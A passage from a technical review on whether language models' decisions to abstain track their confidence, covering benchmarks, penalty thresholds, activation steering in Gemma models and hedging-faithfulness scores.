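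The evidence for name recognition has since become weaker. To make the model refuse, the original experiments added a vector about twice as large as the model's own activations at that point, and such a large change may have effects that never occur in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, copied only values that the feature takes on real questions. In their installation test, they give a question about a known entity the value from a matched question about an unknown one, then measure how much of the usual difference in abstention appears:

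ρ = (abstention with the copied value − normal abstention) / (usual difference in abstention).

If a model declines 70% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of questions about known ones, and the copied value raises the rate for known entities to 16%, then ρ is 6 percentage points out of 60, or 0.1. Che and Li found that installing the published features reproduced only a small fraction of the difference in abstention. Abstention rose substantially only when they pushed the "unknown" feature beyond its natural range.

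Other representations of familiarity may affect abstention more. Che and Li also tested the average difference between a model's activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing this difference strongly increased abstention, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carried the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, removing it had more effect than installing it, which suggests that abstention depended partly on familiarity but also needed something else. Both are small, older models, and these experiments didn't measure confidence in particular answers.

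Kumaran and colleagues' work on Gemma 3 27B suggests that the particular answers matter. They trained probes on the model's Phase 1 activations and tested how well these predicted abstention beyond what measured confidence could explain. The remaining signal had an AUROC of 0.62 at the end of the question, before the model had read the options, and 0.77 after the options. The model should already have recognised any familiar name in the question by the earlier point, so much of the additional information must come from reading the options. But many of the options are also names, so recognising them could still contribute.

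### Unanswerable questions

Benchmarks for abstention often test whether a model declines questions that have no proper answer, rather than whether its abstention follows its confidence. *AbstentionBench* (2025), for example, includes questions with missing context. According to its subtitle, reasoning models "Fail on Unanswerable Questions". Ling and colleagues report that it found fine-tuning reduced abstention performance by 24%. Liu and colleagues describe a medical counterpart, MetaMedQA, which contains invented concepts, malformed questions and altered answers. They consider the wider evidence mixed on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge.

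A failure on such a benchmark is a safety problem, but it isn't direct evidence that a model ignores its confidence. If someone asks when the second Forth Bridge on the Moon opened, a model should decline because it is almost certain that no such bridge exists. A model that answers may have missed the false premise and so had no doubt to act on.

*AbstentionBench* also uses a language model to judge the replies, and defines abstention broadly enough to include "I don't know", expressions of high uncertainty and objections to the question itself. This definition is reasonable for deciding whether a reply would mislead a user. But to test whether confidence guides abstention, an experimenter would have to separate refusals from hedged answers and replies that correct a premise, and would also need a measure of the model's confidence before it replied.

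## Changing the cost of a wrong answer

A model that declines questions when its confidence is low may only be applying a fixed confidence threshold. If it weighs its confidence against the penalty for a mistake, it should also decline more often as the penalty grows. To test this, an experimenter keeps the questions the same and changes how many points a wrong answer loses.

### The threshold rule

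The scoring is the same as in the Forth Bridge example: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a loss of λ points for a wrong answer. At confidence c, answering is worth c − λ(1 − c) points on average, so a model should answer only when

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

If λ is 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. At a confidence of 0.7, answering is worth 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 points, so the model should abstain. At 0.9 it is worth 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5 points, so the model should answer.

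Other scoring rules give the same threshold. An exam could give 1 point for a right answer, 0.8 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. For a threshold τ, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − τ for a right answer and deducts τ for a wrong one, so a threshold of 0.8 means gaining 0.2 or losing 0.8. Both rules are the λ = 4 rule with the scores shifted or rescaled. A model that maximises its average score should therefore make the same choices under all three. If it doesn't, it is responding to the wording as well as the stakes.

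Wang and colleagues use two measures to compare a model's choices with this rule. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model follows the rule, given its stated confidence. Regret is the number of points that a choice that breaks the rule loses on average, again judged by the stated confidence. Dividing regret by 1 + λ gives normalized regret, which equals the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold.

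For example, suppose λ is 4 and a model answers five questions with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.7 and 0.5. It should have abstained on the last two, so its policy consistency is 60%. Its regret is 0.5 points on the fourth question and 1.5 on the fifth, or 0.1 and 0.3 after dividing by 5. Its normalized regret averages 0.08 over all five questions.

Neither measure accounts for whether the answers are right. If the same model had reported 95% confidence on every question, it would have had perfect policy consistency and no regret, even if all five answers were wrong. An overconfident model that always answers can therefore score better than one that reports its uncertainty but doesn't act on it.

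### Penalties of up to 100 points

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues published RiskEval, a test of this kind. They tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems). In the prompt, they stated the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstaining, and asked the model for its confidence along with its answer. They didn't mention the threshold, which is the confidence above which answering scores better on average than abstaining. It rose from 9% when the penalty for a wrong answer was 0.1 to 99% when the penalty was 100.

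Abstention barely changed over this range. Wang and colleagues then calculated how the models would have scored if an outside program had applied the threshold rule to their stated confidence. The table shows three of the results for Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. Normalized utility is the average score divided by 1 + λ.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Normalized utility, own choices | Normalized utility, outside rule |
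|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 0.119 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |

GPT-5-nano has the highest regret of the three because it reports the lowest confidence but still answers most of the time. Gemini 3 Flash has lower regret partly because it reports higher confidence, which is also why the outside rule helps it less.

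The size of GPT-5-nano's gain is weak evidence of how well its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which is higher than any of the ten models scored under the outside rule on this benchmark. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from answering less. GPT-5-nano could avoid most of the loss by not guessing on very hard questions when a mistake loses at least 10 points, even without precise confidence in each answer.

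On GSM8K the outside rule made little difference because the models rarely made mistakes. It lowered GPT-5-nano's average score across all penalties from 0.434 to 0.425, because the model gave an average confidence of only 81% on problems it nearly always solved.

The models' stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be correct. But their choices to answer or abstain didn't change either, and an internal confidence that differs from the stated one is unlikely to explain this. Even a model with an internal confidence of 97% should stop answering once the penalty passes about 32 points. If its internal confidence in each answer were fixed, a model that took the penalty into account would abstain at the same rate throughout only if nearly all those confidence levels were below 9% or above 99%.

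### Telling the model the threshold

In the last phase of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues left out the penalty and told each model the threshold, T%, directly. They instructed the model to estimate silently the probability that its answer was right. It should give the number of its answer if that probability was above T%, and otherwise choose option 5, which meant asking "an oracle LLM" for advice. Each model saw the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions as before at 11 values of T.

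GPT-4o abstained more often when the threshold T was higher and less often when its Phase 1 confidence was higher. The two effects were about equally strong. Adding confidence to a regression that already included the threshold raised its pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24.

Kumaran and colleagues summarise each model's policy by its indifference threshold, the value of T at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. For a model with confidence C, this is

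T₅₀ = shift + scale × C.

The scale is how many points the indifference threshold rises for each extra point of confidence. The shift moves the threshold up or down by the same amount at every level of confidence. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so at 80% confidence it would switch at a threshold of 80%.

GPT-4o had a scale of 1.80 and a shift of −97.6, so at 80% confidence its indifference threshold was 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46%. If the prompt set the threshold at 60%, GPT-4o would usually abstain even though its confidence was 20 points higher than required. At 60% confidence, its indifference threshold was only about 10%. Its choices respond too strongly to its confidence, and it is much more cautious than the prompt requires.

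| Model | Scale | Shift | Indifference threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact compliance | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 1.0 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |

The indifference threshold doesn't measure how consistently a model follows its policy. DeepSeek's threshold is close to the instructed one, but its choices are the least consistent of the three. At 80% confidence and a threshold of 100%, it still has about a 35% chance of answering, according to the fitted curve.

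Gemma's result depended on the prompt. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on about a third above that. Kumaran and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of these, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and they used the one that produced 100% abstention.

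The researchers selected the prompt for strong abstention at the highest threshold, which makes Gemma's response to the threshold less impressive. The effect of confidence is better evidence because they didn't select the prompt for it, but that effect was small. Adding confidence raised Gemma's pseudo-R² only from 0.342 to 0.368, so Gemma's choices depended much more on the threshold in the prompt than on its own measured confidence.

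These results depend on using confidence measured before the choice. When Kumaran and colleagues instead used GPT-4o's confidence from Phase 4 itself, which already reflected the threshold, its correlation with abstention was −0.91, and the threshold's correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.11.

### Stating confidence targets in evaluations

Developers often choose between models by their benchmark scores, which favours models that guess. On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answers almost every question, but over three-quarters of its answers are wrong.

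In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors proposed stating a confidence target in the instructions of each evaluation. Earlier evaluations had often penalised errors without telling the model, so it couldn't adjust for the penalty. They proposed adding the targets to mainstream benchmarks, such as SWE-bench for software patches, because a separate test of hallucination has little influence if the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

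Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They added a line to SimpleQA questions that gave a threshold of 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% and offered the same percentage of a point for abstaining. These thresholds are equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, as they should, but at the two highest, all four scored worse than if they had abstained on every question.

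Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence. An overconfident model can still be acting on its credences, but a model that ignored accurate credences could get the same scores. An evaluation would have to measure confidence separately to distinguish the two.

Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Comparing the answers may have given the models information they weren't using when they decided on their own whether to abstain, though at the higher penalties almost any extra abstention would have helped.

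### Why the results disagree

Models may be able to apply a threshold but not work one out from a penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues that partly supports this. Models made better choices when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and reasoning about expected value. Arithmetic is unlikely to be the obstacle for strong models, which could calculate bets on a fair coin in Pal and colleagues' experiment.

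Telling small models the threshold doesn't reliably make them follow it. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording to test 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Abstention should have risen when the stated threshold went from 50% to 90%, but it fell by 5.5 percentage points. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which no fixed level of confidence in the answer can justify. This happened on an average of 13.5% of questions per model, and on 40% for the worst model. The experiment couldn't rule out that the stated threshold itself changed the models' confidence.

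Moon also gave the models the confidence figure. Each prompt included the model's own answer, the probability that it was right (for example, 70%), and the threshold. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average score was 0.037. It rose to 0.182 when the prompt contained the same numbers but no question or answer, so some models could apply the rule better to bare numbers than to their own answers. Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger model, scored 0.46 when given the confidence figure for its own answers. But when it had to judge its own confidence, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only about 3 points.

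The wording of the prompt affects how often models abstain much more than the threshold does. At a threshold of 75%, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", and average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. With this line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Abstention was already too high to rise much, and a model that gave nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being right would also behave this way. But four other models hardly responded to the threshold either, though they abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions in this format.

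RiskEval's prompt may have had the opposite effect, because it included the instruction "Provide your best answer". Wang and colleagues added an instruction to use confidence when deciding whether to abstain, and it made almost no difference. However, the new prompt still contained the request for a best answer, so the two instructions conflicted. A prompt that presented answering and abstaining as equal options would be a fairer test.

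The alternatives to answering also differed. In RiskEval, abstaining earned nothing, whereas in Phase 4 it brought advice from an oracle with no stated penalty. A model aiming for the right answer has good reason to ask an oracle even when it is fairly confident, which could explain some of GPT-4o's caution. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although even a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. Moon also reports that in *I-CALM* (2026), the reward for abstaining affected models' choices far more than the penalty for errors did.

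Capability doesn't explain why GPT-4o, released in 2024, responded to a threshold while newer models in RiskEval ignored penalties. But it may matter when the task is the same. Moon's small models didn't respond to Kalai and colleagues' wording, while the four frontier models did. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer model than any in RiskEval, switched close to the right threshold whether the prompt stated the threshold or described costs or bets. RiskEval's result may therefore not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

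Finally, a model may simply prefer to answer. As with the model that was averse to errors in the example about identifying beliefs and desires together, its choices then depend on a value that the experimenter didn't set. If giving an answer is worth an extra b points to the model, its threshold becomes

(λ − b)/(1 + λ).

With b = 2, the threshold at λ = 4 is 0.4 instead of 0.8, so the model would answer many questions it should decline. At λ = 100, the threshold is 0.97, and the preference makes almost no difference. A preference of fixed size would therefore produce too much answering at low penalties and a sharp rise in abstention at high ones. RiskEval didn't find this pattern. Either the preference is worth many more points than the penalties, or the models aren't weighing the points at all. A habit of answering regardless of the scoring rule would fit the results better, and the prompt's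 request for a best answer would strengthen that habit.

Phase 4 therefore gives better evidence than RiskEval that confidence can affect abstention, but it doesn't test whether a model takes into account the penalty for a wrong answer. A model can compare its confidence with a threshold in the prompt without working out how many points it could lose. An experimenter could test the two abilities separately by giving the same model the same questions in otherwise identical prompts, one stating a threshold and the other the equivalent penalty.

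### Training models to respond to risk

Developers can also train a model to abstain by penalising wrong answers during reinforcement learning, a training method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The size of the penalty affects how confident the model should be before it answers. The TruthRL method gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) shows that this sets an implicit threshold of 50%, because an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. These rewards alone don't train a model to use a stricter threshold for riskier questions.

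A penalty can also teach a model to abstain on almost everything. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K problems with penalties of different sizes for wrong answers. The model was initially right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering all of them breaks even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. With lower penalties, it kept answering. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

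This model had learned to respond to its average chance of success but not to its chance on each problem. The threshold for answering at the higher penalty was about 90%, so a model that used its confidence in each answer would have kept answering the problems it reliably solved. If an experimenter compared only the abstention rates of models trained with low and high penalties, this model would still look sensitive to risk.

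One way to train a single model for many levels of risk is to put the threshold in the prompt and change the rewards to match. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* takes this approach, but cautions that the reward encourages the model to use its probability of success without ensuring that the model can estimate that probability accurately. Earlier attempts had mixed results. Moon reports that Mohamadi and colleagues found in 2025 that a single model trained with varying penalties responded only weakly to them. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than a threshold applied outside the model when the penalty was high.

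Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The right choice in each example depended on the original model's estimate of the probability that its answer was correct, recalibrated against actual results. The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a lower threshold that it hadn't seen in training. Another version, trained at four thresholds, answered less often as the threshold rose: 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

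Both versions remained sensitive to irrelevant wording. At a threshold of 75%, adding "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question raised the share of questions they answered to over 90%.

To check whether the first version had learned to use its own confidence, Moon also trained a control on labels from a different model. If OLMo 3 had learned to decline questions based on what it knew, training on its own labels should have worked better. It didn't, so Moon concludes that the model had learned which questions are generally difficult. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own labels worked slightly better, which suggests that this kind of training can sometimes teach a model to use information about its own knowledge.

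## Changing the internal confidence signal

In the first two phases of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, models abstained more often when their confidence was lower, but a common cause of both, such as an unfamiliar name in the question, could produce that pattern. Statistical controls remove only the common causes that researchers think of and measure.

An intervention changes the confidence signal while the question stays the same. If the model then abstains more often, the obscurity of the name in the question can't explain the difference. But the intervention has to change confidence without directly changing something else that affects abstention, such as the model's readiness to say "I don't know".

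### Building a confidence vector

In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could read and alter. For each token, Gemma passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers that each add to it. Activation steering adds one more list of numbers, the steering vector, to the residual stream.

The researchers first gave Gemma a separate set of questions with the option to abstain. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model's choice, and calculated a margin for each question:

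m = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − C₅.

Here C₁ to C₄ are the model's rescaled probabilities for the four real options, and C₅ is its probability of abstaining. The researchers kept only questions that Gemma answered correctly, so that the vector wouldn't reflect a difference between right and wrong answers. They picked 25 questions from the 75 with the highest margins and 25 from the 75 with the lowest, making sure that no option number made up more than 28% of either group.

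In the high-margin group, Gemma's average confidence was 0.64 and its average probability of abstaining was 0.12. In the low-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The high-confidence vector is the high-margin group's average residual stream minus the low-margin group's, and the low-confidence vector is its negative.

Kumaran and colleagues scaled the vector to 3% of the size of the residual stream and multiplied it by factors from 0.5 to 2. They tested it on 500 new questions, adding it at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without steering. The strongest low-confidence steering raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%, both averaged over layers 30 to 40.

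A disturbance that only confused the model would probably have had similar effects in both directions, so the vector must carry something relevant to abstention. But low-confidence steering wasn't good at making the model withhold its wrong answers. Under low-confidence steering, Gemma got 59.2% of its remaining answers right, compared with 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence steering, when it answered almost everything. If it had kept only the third of its answers with the highest Phase 1 confidence, about 66% would have been right. This estimate is based on an AUROC of 0.63 and the same bell-curve assumption as the earlier estimate for GPT-4o.

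### What the mediation analysis can separate

Steering could reduce abstention by raising the model's confidence or by lowering the confidence it requires before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues compared these two routes using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

Their first mediator is the net confidence shift, which is the change in the highest probability among the four real options minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Their second is the change in the decision rule. To measure it, they fitted two curves relating the highest real-option probability to abstention, one without steering and one with steering, then took the difference between the curves at each trial's confidence.

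Each unit of steering strength changed abstention by a total of −0.82 on the logistic scale. The route through the confidence shift accounted for −0.55 (67%) and the route through the decision rule for −0.22 (26%). The direct effect was −0.32. The three add up to about a third more than the total because, as the paper acknowledges, effects in a logistic regression don't add exactly. The 67% is therefore only a rough indication of the confidence shift's contribution, not a true share of the total.

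A more serious problem is that the first mediator consists of the same probabilities that determine the choice. Gemma picks the most probable option, so it abstains whenever abstaining is more probable than every real answer. Anything that makes it start or stop abstaining must therefore change the difference between the probability of abstaining and that of the most probable real answer.

Suppose steering only doubles the weight of option 5 and leaves the relative weights of the four answers unchanged. The table starts from Gemma's average probabilities without steering.

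| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best real answer | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Other three answers together | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Abstain (option 5) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Best answer's share of the four real answers | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The model switches from answering to abstaining, and the analysis records a net confidence shift of −0.22, even though the model favours its best answer over the other three exactly as much as before. The best answer's share of the total probability on the four answers, shown in the last row, would be a better mediator because it stays the same if the model is only being pulled towards abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues use probabilities rescaled in this way to compare Phases 1 and 2, but not in the mediation analysis.

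The second mediator doesn't solve the problem. Kumaran and colleagues fitted the steered curve to the same abstentions that the mediator is meant to explain, and a pull towards option 5 could show up in either route. When they repeated the analysis with controls for question difficulty, the confidence route's share rose slightly, to about 71%. A stronger steering effect on easier questions is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the controls don't separate confidence from a tendency to abstain.

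### Controls for a tendency to abstain

The vector has the same ambiguity. The model was more than twice as likely to abstain on the low-margin questions as on the high-margin ones, so the difference between them may include a tendency to choose option 5 as well as low confidence. Kumaran and colleagues built the vector this way because they wanted the representation the model uses when it can abstain. They also point out that steering worked best at intermediate layers, peaking at layer 31, which suggests that it acted before the model computed its final output. But a tendency to abstain could also form at those layers.

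The vector can also pick up the common cause. If high-margin questions contain more familiar names than low-margin ones, the vector would represent familiarity as well as confidence. An experimenter could avoid this by building the vector from runs of the same question with the options in different orders, since reordering changes the model's confidence but not the names.

Several other controls would help:

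- **Random vectors of the same size.** These show how much an arbitrary push changes abstention. They matter less in Phase 3, where opposite vectors had opposite effects.
- **Steering without an option to abstain.** Low-confidence steering should make the probabilities of the four answers more even. A vector that only promotes abstention should leave them alone.
- **Different labels.** If option 5 is a real answer and option 1 means abstaining, a vector that promotes the token "5" should make the model answer more often.
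- **Vectors built without an option to abstain.** These can't include a difference in the probability of choosing it.
- **Other behaviours.** Lower confidence should also lower the model's stated confidence and make it more willing to search for an answer.

The experimenter could also combine steering with the stated thresholds of Phase 4. In that phase, Gemma's indifference threshold rose by 0.66 points for each point of confidence, so steering that lowered its confidence by 20 points should lower the threshold by about 13 points. If steering simply pushed Gemma towards abstaining, the change in threshold would be unlikely to match this prediction at many levels of confidence.

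### The state before the answer

Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes to predict Gemma's confidence from its activations at the last token before its answer in Phase 1, when it had no option to abstain. At layer 37, the probes explained 58% of the variation in log-probability confidence and 39% of the variation in the verbal confidence Gemma later gave in a separate prompt.

Verbal confidence and log-probability confidence have a correlation of only 0.37 in Gemma, so the probes found more than one quantity. The activations explained 27 percentage points more of the variation in verbal confidence than log-probability confidence did alone. Once the activations were in the regression, neither measure helped predict the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures incompletely reflect a richer internal state.

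The result for log-probability confidence is less surprising, because the model computes its answer probabilities from the activations at that same token. The result for verbal confidence is more informative, because the model had not yet answered or been asked for its confidence. The probes could predict neither measure at the end of the question, before the options appeared, so this information must come from processing the options. However, a probe can combine separate pieces of information, such as how familiar each option is, even if the model never combines them into a single estimate.

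These activations still contained information about abstention beyond both confidence measures after the researchers controlled for the whole distribution over the four answers, so that information isn't just a fuller record of the answer probabilities. It also doesn't seem to be hidden knowledge of which answers were right. When the researchers trained a probe to predict correctness and removed what the two confidence measures explained, the remainder predicted abstention no better than chance (AUROC 0.51).

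### The state after the answer

Kumaran later looked for a similar signal in Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered. He told the model only afterwards that it could replace its answer with "I don't know". He recorded its activations at the token following the answer, and trained one probe to predict whether the model would replace its answer and another to predict whether the answer was right. The table gives the AUROC of each prediction. The three confidence measures are log-probability confidence, verbal confidence given as a phrase, and verbal confidence given as a number.

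| Basis of the prediction | Later abstention | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, activations at the end of the question | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 4, activations after the answer | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 4, three confidence measures combined | about 0.82 | about 0.66 |
| Gemma 3, activations after the answer | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3, three confidence measures combined | 0.65 | 0.59 |

As with Model A in the ten-question example, the gap between 0.94 and 0.66 doesn't show that the signal isn't a credence. The comparison with measured confidence is more informative, especially in Gemma 3, where the activations contained much more information about the upcoming choice than all three measures combined.

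Kumaran interprets the signal as readiness to commit to an answer. In Gemma 4, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. This is weak evidence that the model represents the signal separately from correctness, because a probe that predicts correctness poorly also estimates the correctness direction poorly.

The trials also formed two clusters along the abstention direction, with about 84% in one and 16% in the other, close to the 85% of trials in which the model committed to an answer and the 15% in which it abstained. Two clusters look more like a decision already made than a degree of belief, which should vary more gradually. But a probe trained to separate two groups tends to exaggerate the distance between them, particularly if the researcher plots the trials used to train it.

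### Steering Gemma 4

Kumaran's steering experiment in Gemma 4 avoids the main weakness of Phase 3 because he built the vectors from trials with no option to abstain. He built one vector by comparing the 100 correctly answered trials with the highest verbal confidence to the 100 with the lowest, and the other by doing the same with log-probability confidence.

The vectors overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers of interest. Kumaran therefore removed from the verbal-confidence vector **v** the part that lay along the log-probability vector:

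**v**_orth = **v** − (**v** · **l̂**)**l̂**,

where **l̂** is the log-probability vector scaled to a length of 1. He then did the reverse to obtain a vector specific to log-probability confidence.

He added each vector at the end of the later prompt, where the model chose A to commit to its answer or B to abstain. Steering toward low confidence with the vector specific to verbal confidence made the model abstain more often than usual on 200 test trials. Steering toward high confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount, perhaps because Gemma 4 already abstained so rarely. The vector specific to log-probability confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so something in each kind of confidence seems able to affect the choice.

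These vectors can't have included a preference for option 5 or the letter B, because neither was available in the trials used to build them. The answer was also fixed before steering began, so steering could change only whether the model kept it. Both features make this experiment better evidence than Phase 3 that a confidence-related signal can cause abstention.

One weakness is that the steering was strong. Kumaran used 12% of the size of the residual stream, twice the maximum in Phase 3, because it was the lowest strength that reliably changed behaviour. Steering also had a clear effect in only one direction, raising abstention, and a general disturbance might do the same. Random vectors are therefore a more important control here than in Phase 3.

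Even if the effect is specific, it may not come from a change in credence, the model's estimate of whether it is right. Kumaran argues that verbal confidence mainly measures readiness to commit, so a vector built from it may change that readiness without changing credence. Kumaran didn't repeat the experiment on Gemma 3, where the two original vectors were too similar to separate cleanly.

### Effects on other behaviours

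Researchers have also used steering to change models' stated confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), Kumaran and five co-authors found that steering at the last token of the answer changed the stated confidence, but steering at the first token didn't. They also blocked the flow of information between tokens, and the results suggested that the model forms its confidence around the end of the answer and retrieves it when asked, rather than computing it at that point.

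*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence rose roughly in proportion to the strength of steering, across sets of maths and factual questions. Both papers show that an internal signal can control what a model reports, but not that the signal also controls a separate action, which would distinguish a credence from a mechanism for producing confidence ratings.

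A vector that changes an action may likewise have little effect on the confidence a model states. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a direction derived from whether models backtrack or commit to an answer. Steering along it changed stated confidence by less than 1 point on average on a scale from 0 to 9. A direction derived from confidence itself usually changed it by more than 2 points when the researchers steered downwards. Steering upwards was harder to compare because many ratings were already near 9. So it would be risky to assume that the Phase 3 vector represents confidence just because it changes abstention.

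An experimenter can also intervene through text, without access to activations. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence expressing confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning and recorded whether the model answered directly or delegated the problem to a tool. Replacing confidence with doubt changed the rate of delegation by a median of 20.6 percentage points in open-weight models, and by 53 to 70 points in larger models.

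However, a median of only 42% of the changed decisions were on the right problems, about 2 points better than picking the same number of problems at random. A model that weighed the sentence against its own confidence should have changed its decision mainly on problems where it was already unsure. These models responded strongly to an expression of confidence but made little use of what they could or couldn't solve. Low-confidence steering in Phase 3 may have worked similarly, since it greatly increased abstention but only slightly improved the accuracy of the remaining answers.

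### Whether the model normally uses the signal

Steering shows the effect of adding a signal, but the model may not rely on that signal without steering. To test this, an experimenter could hold Gemma's activations along the confidence vector at their average value for every question. If Gemma normally uses that signal, whether it abstains should depend less on its Phase 1 confidence, and the slope of −5.57 found in Phase 2 should move towards zero.

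If the slope stayed the same, the model might be using other information or a second copy of the signal elsewhere. Llama 3.1 8B may have a second copy of its familiarity signal.

Steering may also push a signal outside its natural range. Kumaran and colleagues limited the size of their vector relative to the whole residual stream, but a vector 6% of that size could still exceed the normal variation in its direction. Copying values from real high- and low-confidence questions, as Che and Li did with familiarity, would be a safer test.

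Both steering experiments on abstention used Gemma models that answered without reasoning first, so researchers could measure and change the models' uncertainty at a single token. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the method would work on a reasoning model, whose uncertainty may be spread over thousands of tokens. Later reasoning could undo a change made at one of them.

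## Testing hedges and stated confidence

A model that answers a question can still express doubt, for example by saying "probably 1890" or "I'm 60% sure it was 1890". Researchers can test whether the model expresses more doubt when it is less sure, and whether the doubt it expresses matches what it does next, such as standing by the answer or withdrawing it. A model could pass either test and fail the other.

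### Comparing hedges with sampled answers

To test whether hedges respond to uncertainty, an experimenter needs a measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend on the wording. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) recorded a model's answer, sampled 20 more answers to the same question, and used the share that didn't contradict the first one as the model's confidence. The comparison ignores hedges, so "I think it was 1890" agrees with "1890".

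They defined the decisiveness of a claim as the probability that a reader would give it after seeing only the response, and had Google's Gemini Ultra estimate this. For a response with N claims, the faithfulness score is

1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness(Aₙ) − confidence(Aₙ)|,

where Aₙ is the nth claim. Suppose 12 of the 20 sampled answers agree that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, so the model's confidence is 0.6. If it says "It opened in 1890", with a decisiveness of 1, it scores 0.6. If it says "It probably opened in 1890", with a decisiveness of 0.7, it scores 0.9. But if all 20 answers agree, "probably" scores only 0.7, because the hedge is unnecessary.

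A model that never hedges gets a score equal to its average confidence, which would favour models that are usually confident. Yona and colleagues therefore averaged the score within each of ten confidence ranges and then across the ranges. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 on this version.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on questions about obscure subjects and questions people had typed into a search engine. With an ordinary prompt, no model hedged, and scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. Two other prompts asked the models to hedge where they were uncertain. The best scores with these prompts were 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4, both on the questions about obscure subjects, and all other scores were below 0.6. The models began to hedge, but often on claims they repeated consistently, and they still stated some uncertain claims without a hedge.

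### A habitual hedge and a responsive one

The faithfulness score doesn't measure whether a model hedges more when it is less certain. Suppose three models answer the same five questions and are equally confident on each one. The first never hedges. The second says "It may have been" before every answer. The third changes its wording with its confidence, from a plain statement to "I think", but always sounds surer than it is. The table gives the decisiveness of each answer.

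| Confidence (agreement across samples) | No hedges | Habitual hedge | Responsive hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

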